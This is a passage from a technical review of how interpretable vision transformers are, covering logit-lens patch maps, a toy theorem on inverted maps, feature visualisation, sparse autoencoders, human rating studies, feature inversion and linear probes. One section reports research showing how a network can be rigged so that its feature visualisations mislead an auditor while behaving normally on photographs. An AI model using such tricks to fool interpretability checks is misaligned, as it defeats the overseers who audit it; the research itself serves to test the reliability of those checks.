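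This is compatible with the early rise that Vilas and colleagues found, because class identifiability compares classes within one patch, while A compares patches for one class. If "cat" scores 2 in every patch of an image and every other class scores 1, identifiability is perfect everywhere, but the map for "cat" is a single flat colour.

### High-scoring patches that the classifier can do without

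Even an aligned map may not show which patches the prediction depends on. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested this with a related score, the cosine similarity between a patch token and the class token at the end of the network. They removed the highest-scoring patches from the input images of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels. Accuracy didn't fall even with more than half of the patches gone, and at one point it was 1.2 points higher than with the full image. Removing the lowest-scoring patches instead lowered accuracy by up to 60 points when 70% were gone.

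The highest-scoring patch lay inside a box around the object in 42.7% of images for the vision transformer, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet. The transformer's figure was already about this low at the start of training and barely changed as accuracy improved.

That seems hard to square with an A of 98.4% for the same architecture. But the class token holds more than the class, so a patch can resemble it without scoring high for the correct label. The two statistics also respond to different patches. If nine object patches score 5 and the background has one patch at 8 and ninety at 1, the object wins easily on average while the single highest patch lies in the background. (The weights differ as well, since Shi, Yu and Yang trained their own model.)

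Background patches can acquire class information by copying it from the class token. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026) tracked the background patches that develop abnormally long vectors in DINOv2-L/14, a 24-layer model. Before their vectors grew, these patches began to attend strongly to the class token, around layers 13 to 15. In ViT-B/32, however, patches kept their class information when Vilas and colleagues stopped them from attending to the class token, so copying is probably not the general explanation. In both models, attention moves class information between tokens, so the information found in a patch may have originated elsewhere.

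### Training the same network to give opposite maps

Published models differ in too many ways to show what makes a map aligned or inverted. Schaffer and colleagues therefore trained small vision transformers on artificial images. Each image is 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 "object" at a random position. The networks cut each image into 100 patches. They have 12 layers, like ViT-B/16, but their vectors have only 24 numbers.

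For the classifiers, each of 10 or 20 classes has an average object, and the object in an image is a random variation on one of these. For the contrastive models, a second vector replaces the caption. The object and this vector are both noisy versions of the same hidden variable, and the network learns to match them. The noise around the object is always independent of it, so unlike the water around a boat, it gives no information about the class. Any class information in a background token must therefore have come through attention.

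The setting that mattered most was the object-to-background-noise ratio, or OBNR:

OBNR = √(average variance of the object's pixel values / average variance of the background's pixel values)

The object varies more than the background when the OBNR is above 1 and less when it is below 1. At 1, the two vary equally and are hardest to tell apart. Combining the OBNR values with the other settings gave 66 configurations for classifiers and 81 for contrastive models. Schaffer and colleagues trained each configuration with three random seeds and left out 11 contrastive runs that failed to converge.

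| OBNR | Classifiers tended to be | Contrastive models tended to be |
|---|---|---|
| well below 1 | aligned | inverted |
| about 1 | unexplainable | aligned |
| well above 1 | inverted | inverted |

So changing only the data can reverse the map, and so can changing only the random seed. In one contrastive configuration, the three seeds gave one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Models trained on the same task performed about equally well. Where the classifiers' maps were most clearly aligned or inverted, nearly all the classifiers were close to 100% accurate, so the inverted ones hadn't failed to learn the task.

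The implications for photographs are less clear, because real backgrounds aren't independent noise and nobody has measured an OBNR for ImageNet that would predict the map of ViT-B/16 or DeiT-S/16. The seed also seems to matter less in practice, since all the published contrastive models had inverted maps. Still, the experiments show that one can't infer the sign of a map from the model's architecture and accuracy, which are usually all that someone applying the lens knows.

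### One optimal classifier with three kinds of map

Schaffer and colleagues prove that the loss need not favour aligned maps, even if training is perfect. They construct a classification task and a tiny transformer for which infinitely many weight settings give the same optimal predictions but different patch maps.

An image in this task is a list of N numbers z_1, …, z_N. One of them, at a random position, is the object, and comes from a normal distribution with mean μ_i and variance σ_i² if the class is i. All the others are background, with mean 0 and variance σ². The evidence that a number z gives for class i is

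ψ_i(z) = z² / 2σ² − (z − μ_i)² / 2σ_i²

This is, up to a constant, the log-likelihood ratio of z under an object of class i versus background. The object's position is unknown, so the best possible classifier adds up the evidence over all positions, v_i = Σ e^ψ_i(z_n). It then gives class i the logit log v_i + β_i, where the constant β_i depends on how common and how variable the class is.

The transformer computes this with one attention block:

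1. It turns each number into a token that holds a 1, followed by e^ψ_i(z_n) for every class i. The class token starts as a 1 followed by zeros.
2. Attention gives all tokens equal weight, and its value matrix is scaled so that every token receives α times the sum of all tokens. The class token now holds α·v_i for class i, and patch n holds e^ψ_i(z_n) + α·v_i.
3. The head divides each entry by α, takes the logarithm and adds β_i.

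In the class token, α cancels, and the logit is log v_i + β_i whatever α is. In a patch token it doesn't cancel, because the residual connection has kept the patch's own evidence:

S_n = log( e^ψ_i(z_n) / α + v_i ) + β_i

By Theorem 1, for every class that differs from the background, the object scores higher than the background on average if α is positive, and lower if α is −1 or less. This difference disappears in every image as α grows very large in either direction.

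A small example makes this concrete. Take three patches and two equally common classes with means 2 and −2, and let all variances be 1. The evidence for class 1 then simplifies to ψ_1(z) = 2z − 2. Suppose the image is (2, 0, 0), with the object first. The object's evidence is e² ≈ 7.39, each background patch contributes e⁻² ≈ 0.14, and the sum v_1 is about 7.66. For class 2 the sum is only 0.27, so the classifier gives class 1 a probability of 97%. These are the scores for class 1, leaving out β_1, which is the same everywhere:

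| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.04 | 2.71 | 2.05 | aligned |
| −1 | 2.04 | −1.31 | 2.02 | inverted |
| 100 | 2.04 | 2.05 | 2.04 | nearly flat |

The second row shows how a sensible network can have an inverted map. With α = −1, the expression inside the logarithm becomes v_i − e^ψ_i(z_n), the evidence from all patches except patch n. The object scores low because little evidence remains without it, and each background patch scores high because its total includes the object. The map is accurate, but people usually read it as showing how much evidence comes from each patch itself.

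The theorem only covers a network with one attention block, no feed-forward block, and attention that ignores the content of the image. It also requires the vectors to have at least one more dimension than there are classes, but ViT-B/16 has 768 dimensions for 1,000 classes. Finally, the theorem's output head takes a logarithm, which real ones don't. Schaffer and colleagues show that removing the logarithm keeps the predicted class and all three kinds of map, and only makes the probabilities inexact.

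Most importantly, the patch tokens in the example come after the last attention block, so the loss doesn't depend on them. In a real network, the patch tokens of the next-to-last layer do affect the loss through the last layer's attention, which could force them into alignment. But the inverted models in the survey are inverted in the next-to-last layer too, which is better evidence against this possibility than the theorem. The theorem shows that inversion can occur in a perfect classifier without harming its performance. It doesn't predict which kind of map any real model will have.

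### Why early patch tokens need not fit the output head

After layer 3 of 12, a patch token can affect the loss only through the nine remaining layers. Those layers are trained together with the first three, so they can adapt to whatever directions the early layers use. Training makes the early token useful to later layers, but never compares it with the rows of E. The residual stream makes it easy to keep the same directions throughout, as nostalgebraist argued, but a network that did so could still write colours, edges and positions along other directions and leave the class directions mostly unused until the late layers.

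Some of Vilas and colleagues' measurements fit this picture. They measured how often each block's output favoured the correct class more than its input did. Feed-forward blocks did so most often near the end of the network and less often than chance elsewhere. Self-attention blocks did so more often than chance in at least some layers. The weights are also consistent with this, since in deeper blocks the vectors that a block can write into the stream resembled the class prototypes more closely than an untrained network's vectors did.

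The head still returns 1,000 scores for such a token. With 1,000 rows in a 768-dimensional space, it can respond to every direction, so a colour or a position will raise some class scores by accident. Isolated successes in early layers should therefore be distrusted, because a patch of grass may be labelled "green lizard" only because of its colour.

A flat early map could therefore mean either that the layer lacks the class information or that it holds it along other directions. The linear probes on DINOv3-L suggest that much of the information is absent at first, but there is also evidence for the second explanation. Vilas and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the tokens of ViT-B/32, and in some inner layers these identified the class more accurately than the model's own head did. However, a token's score under these classifiers did not predict how much the model's accuracy depended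 on that token, so the model may not use everything a trained classifier can find.

Joseph lists as an open problem whether training a translation for each layer, as Belrose and colleagues did for language models, would make the patch maps clearer. Such a translation would correct for rotated directions, but it needs a training target. In a language model, the target is the model's own final prediction for the same token. ViT-B/16 was never trained to make predictions from its patch tokens, and in CLIP-B/16 the final patch scores are inverted, so the object scores lower than its background. A translation that reproduced those scores perfectly in layer 3 would give an early map with the same inversion.

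## What people can recognise in early-layer features

Input-side methods can reveal features that have no class name, such as corners or shades of green, but a person must decide what the images that activate a unit have in common.

### Making an image that excites a unit

Activation maximisation starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step, always in the direction that makes a chosen unit fire more strongly. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, adapted the method to vision transformers. A unit has one activation f_p(x) for each patch p of an image x, and they searched for the image

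x\* = argmax_x Σ_k [ Σ_p f_p(a_k(x)) − λ TV(a_k(x)) ]

Maximising the activations alone tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit but looks like nothing. The other parts of the formula, the regularisers, work against this. TV is the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so a larger λ favours smoother images. Each a_k is a random alteration of the image, and x\* has to excite the unit under all of them. Ghiasi and colleagues combined three alterations:

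- Jitter shifts the image slightly.
- ColorShift rescales each colour channel and adds a constant to it.
- "Gaussian smoothing", despite its name, adds random noise to every pixel.

In ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers, visualising the keys, queries and values of the attention blocks gave noise-like patterns that looked much the same in early and deep layers. Visualising the 3,072 hidden units of each feed-forward block gave far more readable pictures. In the related ViT-B/32, pictures of these hidden units showed edges and textures in early layers, then parts of objects, and finally whole objects.

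Ghiasi and colleagues suspect that 768 numbers are too few to keep many concepts apart, while 3,072 leave more room. Another possible explanation is that the queries and keys of a head, like the residual stream, have no privileged basis, so a single entry of a key need not stand for anything. The hidden units of a feed-forward block do have a privileged basis, because the non-linear function acts on each unit separately.

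Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, chose not to apply the method behind these readable pictures to vision transformers, because it depends on adding large-scale noise to the image. They regard this as little more than a random search for images that excite the unit, and the pictures became unintelligible again when the noise was smaller or absent. It is therefore hard to tell how much of an early-layer "texture" comes from the unit and how much from the noise.

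Ghiasi and colleagues provided a partial check by pairing each unit's artificial picture with the photographs that activate the unit most and a map of where the unit fires. For one unit in layer 5, the artificial picture looked like gravel. The photograph showed a lizard on a pebbly road, and the unit fired on the pebbles but not the lizard.

### Sparse autoencoders and single patches

Real photographs contain no optimisation artefacts, but they show many things at once. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will all show birds, as Zimmermann and colleagues point out, and a viewer can't tell whether it responds to the feathers, the beaks or the blue sky. Many neurons also respond to several unrelated things, so no single description fits them.

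Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) address this second problem by looking for better directions than the model's own neurons. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes SAEs trained on the residual stream of three 12-layer models: a ViT-B/16 trained on labels, CLIP and DINOv2. For a token's vector x, a TopK SAE computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

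The matrix W_enc computes an activation for each of several thousand features. TopK keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a sum of k directions (columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its activation. The vector b_pre is a learned offset. Training mainly minimises ‖x − x̂‖², the squared error between the original vector x and its reconstruction x̂. Because only k features are available per token, the SAE must learn directions that each account for a lot of x.

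The researchers chose SAEs that left less than 15% of the variance unexplained, so up to that much of a layer's variance may lie outside the features that anyone looked at.

Researchers found that top-activating photographs, the usual way to present a feature, were often uninformative in early layers. An early feature may fire in only one of an image's 196 patches, about half a percent of the picture, so the photographs seem to have nothing in common. When the researchers cropped the photographs to the patches where the feature fired most and put those patches side by side, the early features became consistently readable.

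Cropping assumes that a feature fires because of what is in the patch, but attention can bring in information from elsewhere. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, checked this in a 24-layer CLIP ViT-L/14. They traced each activation back to the input patches that contributed to it, and reviewed the first 100 features of every layer by hand. In layer 22, about 14% of the features fired at a different location from their cause. One feature, named "despair", fired most strongly on a patch of floor but was caused by spilled pills together with a frowning face. Before layer 9 such features were rare, and all of them fired only in the class token, which does not correspond to any part of the image. The judgements were subjective, but the trend is clear enough to say that patch crops are more trustworthy in early layers than in late ones.

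### How readable people found each layer

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measured readability using 640 visualisations per layer, drawn at random from SAE features and ordinary neurons. The researchers rated each one without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. They gave 1 point if they could interpret it, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 for "no", and added a short explanation. Sixteen students with no background in the field followed the same procedure, as a check on the researchers' bias.

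Both groups found features more interpretable than neurons in every layer. Scores were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones. Many middle-layer features responded to things that are hard to put into words, such as vanishing points or the narrow space between two objects.

Early layers are among the most readable when people look at the right part of the input. The logit lens and the Diffusion Lens show almost nothing for these layers, mostly because of limitations in the tools themselves.

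The comparison between layers isn't entirely fair, however, because each visualisation also included class labels and a logit lens reading, which help most with late features. These words may have raised the scores for late features, whereas raters must have relied mainly on the patches for early ones. The raters also judged only whether they saw a pattern, and nobody tested whether it was right.

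The researchers then annotated 200 features in each of 11 layers of the three models, about 6,600 in all, and checked one another's interpretations. Their categories included lines, shapes, colours, textures, positions and objects, as well as "polysemantic" and "uninterpretable". Colours and lines were common in the early layers and objects in the late ones, and the pattern was similar in all three models.

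### Corners, curves and positions

L0#5 (feature 5 in layer 0, the first of ViT-B/16's 12 layers) detects L-shaped corners. It fires when a corner lies inside one patch, but not when the same corner is split across several patches.

Suppose the corner of a window frame falls in the middle of a patch 16 pixels wide. That patch contains both edges and the point where they meet, so L0#5 fires. If the camera moves slightly and the corner lands on a boundary of the grid, one patch may contain only the vertical edge and its neighbour only the horizontal one. Neither patch shows an L, so L0#5 does not fire. A convolutional filter would respond in both cases because it slides across the image. Attention could in principle combine the two edges even in the first layer, but it evidently doesn't for this feature.

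The L shape is obvious in the cropped patches, but people who see the whole photographs are unlikely to notice it, since the photographs might show objects as different as a window, a book and a street sign.

The researchers studied curve detectors, which earlier work had found in convolutional networks, more closely. They drew artificial images with a curve in every patch, varying the angle and curvature. For each feature and angle, they recorded the highest activation across all patches in the images with that angle. Each curve detector in the second layer responded to a specific angle, and together they covered the full range of angles.

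These artificial images are better evidence than a set of similar-looking patches because only the curve varied, whereas in photographs a curve might always come with a certain colour or texture. But all the artificial images contained curves, so the test shows which angle a feature responds to most strongly, not whether it would respond just as strongly to a straight line.

Some features respond to a place in the image, whatever is there. To find them automatically, the researchers calculated the mutual information between a feature's firing and the position of the patch:

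I = (1/T) Σ_p [ r_p log(r_p / r) + (1 − r_p) log((1 − r_p) / (1 − r)) ]

T is the number of patches, r_p is how often the feature fires at position p, and r is how often it fires overall. If the feature fires equally often everywhere, every r_p equals r and I is zero. If it always fires in one row of the 14 by 14 grid and never elsewhere, I is about 0.26 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if I was above 0.05. (A feature that fires at exactly one of the 196 positions scores only 0.03, so this search may miss the sharpest detectors.)

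In early layers, position detectors tended to fire for particular rows, columns or patches. In deeper layers the patterns were more diffuse, probably because attention had mixed the positions. Together the detectors covered the whole image. Probes for position provide a separate check.

### What automatic labels miss

Annotating thousands of features by hand is slow, so researchers often let another model do it. Dorszewski and colleagues, who found that colours dominate layer 1 of four 12-layer vision transformers, used a method named CLIP-Dissect:

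1. CLIP measures how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each of 113,305 images.
2. The vision transformer processes the same images, and the method records how strongly each neuron fires on each one.
3. For each neuron, the method picks the word c with the highest score log E[p(c | B)] − λ log p(c), where B is the set of images that excite the neuron most.

The score's first term is high when the word fits the neuron's top images. The second term lowers the score of words that fit most images, since they give little information about the neuron.

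Dorszewski and colleagues kept only the neurons whose score was above the average for their layer, which left roughly 320 of 768. They found colours in the first layer, objects in the last, and many textures and materials in between. Textures and materials accounted for almost half of the labelled neurons in the middle layers of MAE, a model trained to fill in missing parts of images. The number of different labels grew with depth, from fewer than 100 in early layers to about twice as many in late ones.

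These results agree with the human annotations on the overall trend, but they don't show how readable each layer is. Because each layer has its own threshold, about the same number of neurons pass in every layer, as Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge. The growing number of labels may also partly reflect English vocabulary. Of the 1,450 words the method ended up using, 45 were colours and 449 were objects or machines. Two neurons that respond to different greens would probably both get the label "green", while neurons for a violin and a telescope would get different labels.

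More importantly for early layers, the categories contain no lines, corners or positions. If one of the neurons detected corners, the method would have to give it some other word, or a score too low to pass the threshold. Adding "corner" to the list would help little, because CLIP compares the word with the whole photograph, and a corner 16 pixels wide has little effect on the match. A position detector is even harder to label, because it can fire in almost any photograph and its top images may have no content in common.

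One possible solution is to describe small parts of the image in free text. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided each image into a 4 by 4 grid of tiles and had a vision-language model caption each tile. A language model used the captions and a feature's activations on five images to guess what the feature responds to. It then predicted the feature's activations on new images, using only this guess and the new images' captions. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and real activations.

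The average score was 0.35 in one set-up. It was about zero when the captions were shuffled, so the captions carry relevant information. But Chiaburu and colleagues warn that captioning discards visual detail, and most words in the resulting explanations were generic. The tiles would also be too large for a feature like L0#5. Each is 56 pixels wide and covers an area of about 12 patches, so a caption might describe a window without mentioning the corner.

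They also compared 27 combinations of SAE, encoder and dataset, and found no strong correlation between this score and any standard metric, such as how sparse the features are or how well they reconstruct the vectors. An SAE that does well on one of these metrics may therefore still have features that people can't interpret.

### Pictures that mislead

Human raters avoid the vocabulary problem, but they can only judge what they see, and a clear visualisation can be wrong. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualisations were unrelated to how the networks process photographs.

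In one experiment on InceptionV1, a convolutional network, Geirhos and colleagues combined a unit that responds to feathers with one that responds to doughnuts. They added a circuit with a small classifier to distinguish photographs from the synthetic images that arise during activation maximisation, which is easy because those images start as noise and never look like photographs. The circuit passed on only the feather signal for photographs and only the doughnut signal for synthetic images. The combined unit therefore responded to feathers in every normal use, but activation maximisation produced an image of a doughnut. When the researchers manipulated all the units of the last layer in this way, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

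Whoever built the model could thus deceive an auditor who relies on such pictures. Ordinary networks contain no such circuit, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They made visualisations for the classes in its last layer, fed them back through the network, and compared the activations with those for photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a visualisation of a class differed from those for photographs of that class about as much as the activations for photographs of other classes did.

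This result is weaker evidence about early layers than it seems, because the experiment only visualised units in the last layer. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a good visualisation may differ from photographs in its low-level features.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a limit that applies to any layer. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and wants to predict its activation for other images. If they always guess the midpoint, they are never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. For neural networks in general, no other method based on the two extreme images guarantees a smaller maximum error, because for any unit there is another with the same extremes whose activations for other images differ enough to make the prediction wrong by that much.

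Top-activating patches have the same weakness, because they show only the extremes. L0#5 may respond most strongly to L-shaped corners and half as strongly to something quite different. The artificial curves are more informative because they show the response at every angle, not only at the best one. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network, not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

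### Can people predict what a unit will do?

Someone who understands a unit should be able to predict when it will fire. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people images that strongly excite a unit of InceptionV1, followed by two copies of a new photograph. Each copy had a square covering a different part, and participants said which one they thought excited the unit more. They were right 68% of the time with synthetic visualisations and 66% to 67% with photographs or other alternatives. With no example images they were right 60% of the time, so the synthetic visualisations improved accuracy by only 8 percentage points.

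People did better on an easier task in a 2023 study of nine models by Zimmermann and colleagues. After seeing the photographs that activated a unit most, they had to pick which of two different photographs activated it more strongly, and they were right about 80% of the time. For most of the models, including a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, their accuracy had little relation to layer depth. In CLIP's vision transformer, however, they did clearly better on later layers than on early ones.

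This may not contradict the high ratings for early features, because Zimmermann and colleagues tested single neurons, not SAE features, and showed participants whole photographs. An early neuron that responds to one small patch would do badly in such a test, however simple its pattern. Their result for CLIP may therefore be another case of a method hiding what an early layer represents.

They also made the task slightly harder for two convolutional networks, by taking the preferred photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply. People had recognised what activates a unit most strongly, but did not understand how it responds to more ordinary images. The raters of early features saw only top-activating examples, so their understanding may be just as limited.

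In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the two-photograph task. They replaced the top photographs with ones from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to chance (50%), but it was 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, because participants could still see the images that excite the unit least and rule out the photograph that resembled them. Relative to these baselines, ViT-B/32 was more interpretable than the ResNet-50, although its raw score was lower. The baseline may also differ between layers, which is another reason not to rely on the comparison of depths in CLIP.

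Colin and colleagues designed a test of whether people can predict where a feature fires, and ran it on SAE features from six vision transformers. Participants study the images that activate a feature most strongly, with maps of where it fires, and then click on the place in a new image where they expect it to fire. They aren't given a wrong answer that they could rule out. A score of 50 corresponds to chance and 100 to a click on the strongest spot. The median was 86 for a ViT-B trained on labels, 79.7 for CLIP and 71 for DINOv2.

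In a companion task, participants described features in their own words and rated how confident they were. They were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the least agreement between descriptions. The layer-by-layer ratings also measure confidence, since participants were reporting whether they felt able to interpret a feature. Early layers could therefore have received high ratings partly because a green patch or a line feels easy to understand.

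Colin and colleagues tested only each model's last representation, so their scores don't show whether people can predict early-layer features. They found that models whose features fire in small, well-defined areas scored higher. Early features mostly fire in such areas, so they might score well too. Running the same click test on layer 1 or 2 would check this.

### Whether the model uses a feature that people recognise

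Even if everyone could predict exactly where L0#5 fires, the classifier might not use it. An SAE learns directions that reconstruct a layer's vectors, and its training doesn't depend on what later layers do with those vectors. This is a particular concern in the first layers, whose vectors are still close to the pixels. Sparse dictionaries trained directly on photographs also learn edge features, because photographs are full of edges. An edge feature in layer 0 may therefore reflect the structure of photographs more than how the network processes them.

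To find out whether a model uses a feature, one has to change the feature and see what happens to the output. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* tested features that mislead the model in this way, such as a graffiti detector in layer 9 (counting from 0) that contributes to the class "freight car". Removing such features made the ViT better at distinguishing images of the real object from images that contained only the misleading cue, and barely changed its overall accuracy. The paper's evidence that the model uses early features, such as line and curve detectors, comes mainly from circuits, which link features across layers using estimates of how strongly one affects the next.

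## What early layers retain about the image: reconstruction and probes

A recognisable feature is only one direction of a token's vector, and even a full set of SAE features leaves part of the vector unexplained. Two older methods use the whole vector. Feature inversion trains a network to rebuild the photograph from a layer, and a linear probe predicts a single property of the photograph, such as the distance to the surface shown in a patch. Neither method depends on the model's output head or on anyone recognising a feature, so both can test whether an early layer that looks blank still holds information about the image.

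### Rebuilding the photograph

Let x be a photograph and h all its tokens at a given layer. Feature inversion trains a network g on many photographs to minimise the squared error ‖x − g(h)‖², then measures the error on new ones. The best possible g returns the average of all the photographs that could have produced h, so anything the layer has discarded comes out blurred. If h kept the shape of a bus but not its colour, red and blue buses would come out in the same average colour. A high error is much less informative than a low one, because the layer may have lost the detail or g may have failed to learn how to extract it.

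It matters that g receives only h, because a picture made using the image itself can show details that h has lost. In *Vision Transformer Visualization*, Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022) made detailed pictures of ViT-B/16's patch embedding, the stage before layer 1 of 12, and concluded that it already carries "rich semantic details". To picture one number of the embedding, they multiplied a filter by the patch, pixel by pixel. That number is the sum of 768 such products, but the picture shows them before they are summed. The photograph would be visible in the products with almost any filter, so these pictures are little evidence of what the embedding retains.

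Early work on feature inversion trained a separate inverse network for every layer, which means training many parameters when the model is large. In *Understanding Transformer-based Vision Models through Inversion*, Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues (2024) instead divide the model into stages, train an inverse for each stage separately, and chain the inverses to reconstruct the pixels. For a model with p parameters in n equal stages, separate inverses would need about (n + 1)p/2 parameters, while the chain needs only p.

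They applied this to ViT-B/16 and to DETR, an object detector that puts a convolutional network in front of its transformer layers. For ViT-B/16 they trained only two inverses, one for the patch embedding and one for all 12 layers together.

Rathjens and colleagues trained a small network to invert the patch embedding. The embedding multiplies 768 pixel values by a square matrix, so the matrix's inverse should recover the pixels without any training, but they found this inverse to be ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the embedding become large errors in the pixels. Suppose a patch has only two pixels, with brightness 0.6 and 0.4, and the embedding stores their sum, 1.0, and a hundredth of their difference, 0.002. If the second number is off by 0.01, the recovered difference is 1.2 instead of 0.2, and the recovered pixels are 1.1 and −0.1. So although the embedding loses nothing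 in exact arithmetic, it stores some detail so faintly that a small error destroys it.

ViT-B/16 kept fine detail throughout. Its reconstruction error was higher after layer 12 than after the patch embedding, but well below DETR's at both stages. When Rathjens and colleagues recoloured objects in the photographs, the new colours survived in every ViT reconstruction. Reconstructions from DETR's later stages drifted back towards typical colours, and a giraffe they had turned grey came out yellow.

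They could also test the layers in between, because a token's vector has the same length at every layer and so works with either inverse. Shapes and colours remained visible at every layer, although the pictures got worse further from the layer the inverse was trained on. This is encouraging for the early layers, because a mismatched decoder is more likely to hide information than to reveal it. However, these results are pictures, with no error figure for each layer. The best measurements come from the decoders that Shi and colleagues trained on DINOv3-L, which recovered the photograph far more accurately from an early layer than from the last.

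### Does the detail come from the layer or the decoder?

A trained decoder can invent details that the vectors lack. Rathjens and colleagues tested for this by replacing a random 20% of the tokens with identical noise. In DETR's standard reconstructions, plausible content appeared in place of the noise, so nobody could have told which tokens had been replaced. In ViT-B/16, the noise appeared in exactly the patches whose tokens they had replaced, and the rest of the picture was unaffected. The same happened when they replaced the tokens before layer 1 and let all 12 layers process them.

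So the detail in the ViT reconstructions comes from the tokens, and each patch's detail comes mainly from its own token. We can't say the same of DETR. A sharp reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that the vectors hold the detail until someone has damaged them and checked that the reconstruction gets worse.

Rathjens and colleagues also fine-tuned a ViT in which patch tokens could not attend to one another and only the class token could gather information from them. It reached about 69% accuracy on ImageNet, against 76% for the standard model. Much of the classification evidently works even when each patch token describes only its own patch, so training would put little pressure on the network to discard local detail.

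### What a linear probe can read at each depth

For a token h, a linear probe computes

prediction = w · h + b

Training adjusts only the probe's weights w and constant b, not the vision transformer. The probe is deliberately weak because a large network could work out almost any property from the pixels by itself. A linear probe succeeds only if the layer already represents the property along some direction.

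In 2021, Raghu and colleagues used linear probes to predict an image's class from different layers of several vision transformers. In the 12-layer ViT-B/32, a probe on the average of all tokens did about as well as one on the class token until the last several layers. Probes on individual patch tokens did very poorly. The class describes the whole image, so a probe limited to one patch may fail even when the layer contains enough information.

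Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, probed a ViT-B/16 for two properties of individual patches: whether the patch contains a boundary that most human annotators had marked, and its average distance from the camera in indoor scenes. The boundary score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the patches and about 0.34 for a random one. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026), in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, trained probes on a closely related ViT-B/16 to identify which of the 196 grid positions a token occupies. They first shuffled the contents of the patches so that the probes couldn't use clues such as sky at the top.

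| Property | Before layer 1 | After layer 3 | After layer 5 | After layer 8 | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position (chance 0.5%) | 100% | 98.9% | 71.3% | 26.8% | 8.1% (layer 11) |
| Boundary, average precision | 0.456 | 0.817 | 0.833 | 0.803 | 0.617 (layer 12) |
| Distance, average error | 1.13 m | 1.08 m | 0.88 m | 0.88 m | 0.99 m (layer 12) |

Probes read position most easily at the start, and less easily in later layers. Boundaries are hard to read before layer 1, even though all the pixel information is present. The patch embedding is a weighted sum of pixels, and the probe takes a weighted sum of the embedding, so if an edge from dark to light raises the probe's score, the same edge from light to dark lowers it. Detecting both requires a non-linear step, which the first layers provide.

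Colour needs no such step, because the average redness of a patch is already a weighted sum of its pixels. A linear probe should therefore be able to recover it before layer 1, apart from an offset that depends on the patch's position. The recolouring experiment is consistent with this.

Sanghavi reports that information about distance peaks two to three layers after information about boundaries, at layer 8 compared with layer 5, and calls this the central finding.

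But the distance error is the same at both layers to a tenth of a centimetre, so the later peak means little. The difference at layer 3 is more convincing, because by then the boundary probe had made 96% of its total improvement and the distance probe only 20%. The distance probe had reached 95% by layer 4, so the real lag is probably about one layer.

Sanghavi also probed a ViT-B/16 with random weights. Its boundary score levelled off at about 0.60, and its distance error was about 1.1 m throughout. Sanghavi suggests that the probe can estimate distance in this model from position, since the floor at the bottom of an indoor photograph is usually closer than the wall above it. The trained model's error at layer 3 is barely lower, at 1.08 m, so a distance probe at that layer may mostly be detecting position.

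The image's class takes the most layers to become decodable. Lei and colleagues trained probes on DINOv3-L that could barely predict the class from the first layer but usually predicted it correctly from the last.

### Interventions on the distance direction

Sanghavi then tried to find out whether the distance signal is more than a correlation. The first experiment removed the probe's direction from every token:

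h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1. The probe's error rose by between 49% and 165%, depending on the layer, while removing random directions usually made little difference. But the error was bound to rise, because w · h′ is always zero and the probe therefore returns the constant b for every patch. As Sanghavi acknowledges, the increase doesn't show that the model uses distance for classification.

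In the second experiment, Sanghavi took 20 pairs of images with very different distances, transferred only the component along ŵ from one image to the other, and measured how much of the change showed up in the probe outputs at later layers. After a transfer at layer 1, 12% of the effect remained at layer 2, while after a transfer at layer 8, 76% remained at layer 9. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. However, each layer has its own probe, and if the probes at layers 1 and 2 learned different directions, the measured effect would shrink even if the network did not change the transferred component.

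### Position patterns that look like image content

Because every patch token carries its position, a picture of a layer can show a pattern that has nothing to do with the photograph. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a simple way to separate the two. It writes the token at place p for image x as

token = μ + μ_p + c_p(x)

The first term, μ, is the average token over all images and positions. The second, μ_p, is the average token at position p minus μ, and the remainder, c_p(x), depends on the image. If patches at positions p and q show the same white wall and have the same c, their tokens still differ by μ_p − μ_q, so a map that colours patches by their vectors will show a gradient or a grid across the uniform wall.

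Yang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Denoising Vision Transformers*, traced such patterns to the position embeddings with three demonstrations:

- They gave DINOv2 an input of zeros, and the feature maps showed much the same patterns as for real photographs.
- A DINOv2 model trained without position embeddings did not have the patterns.
- In a video, the patterns stayed in roughly the same place in the frame while the content changed.

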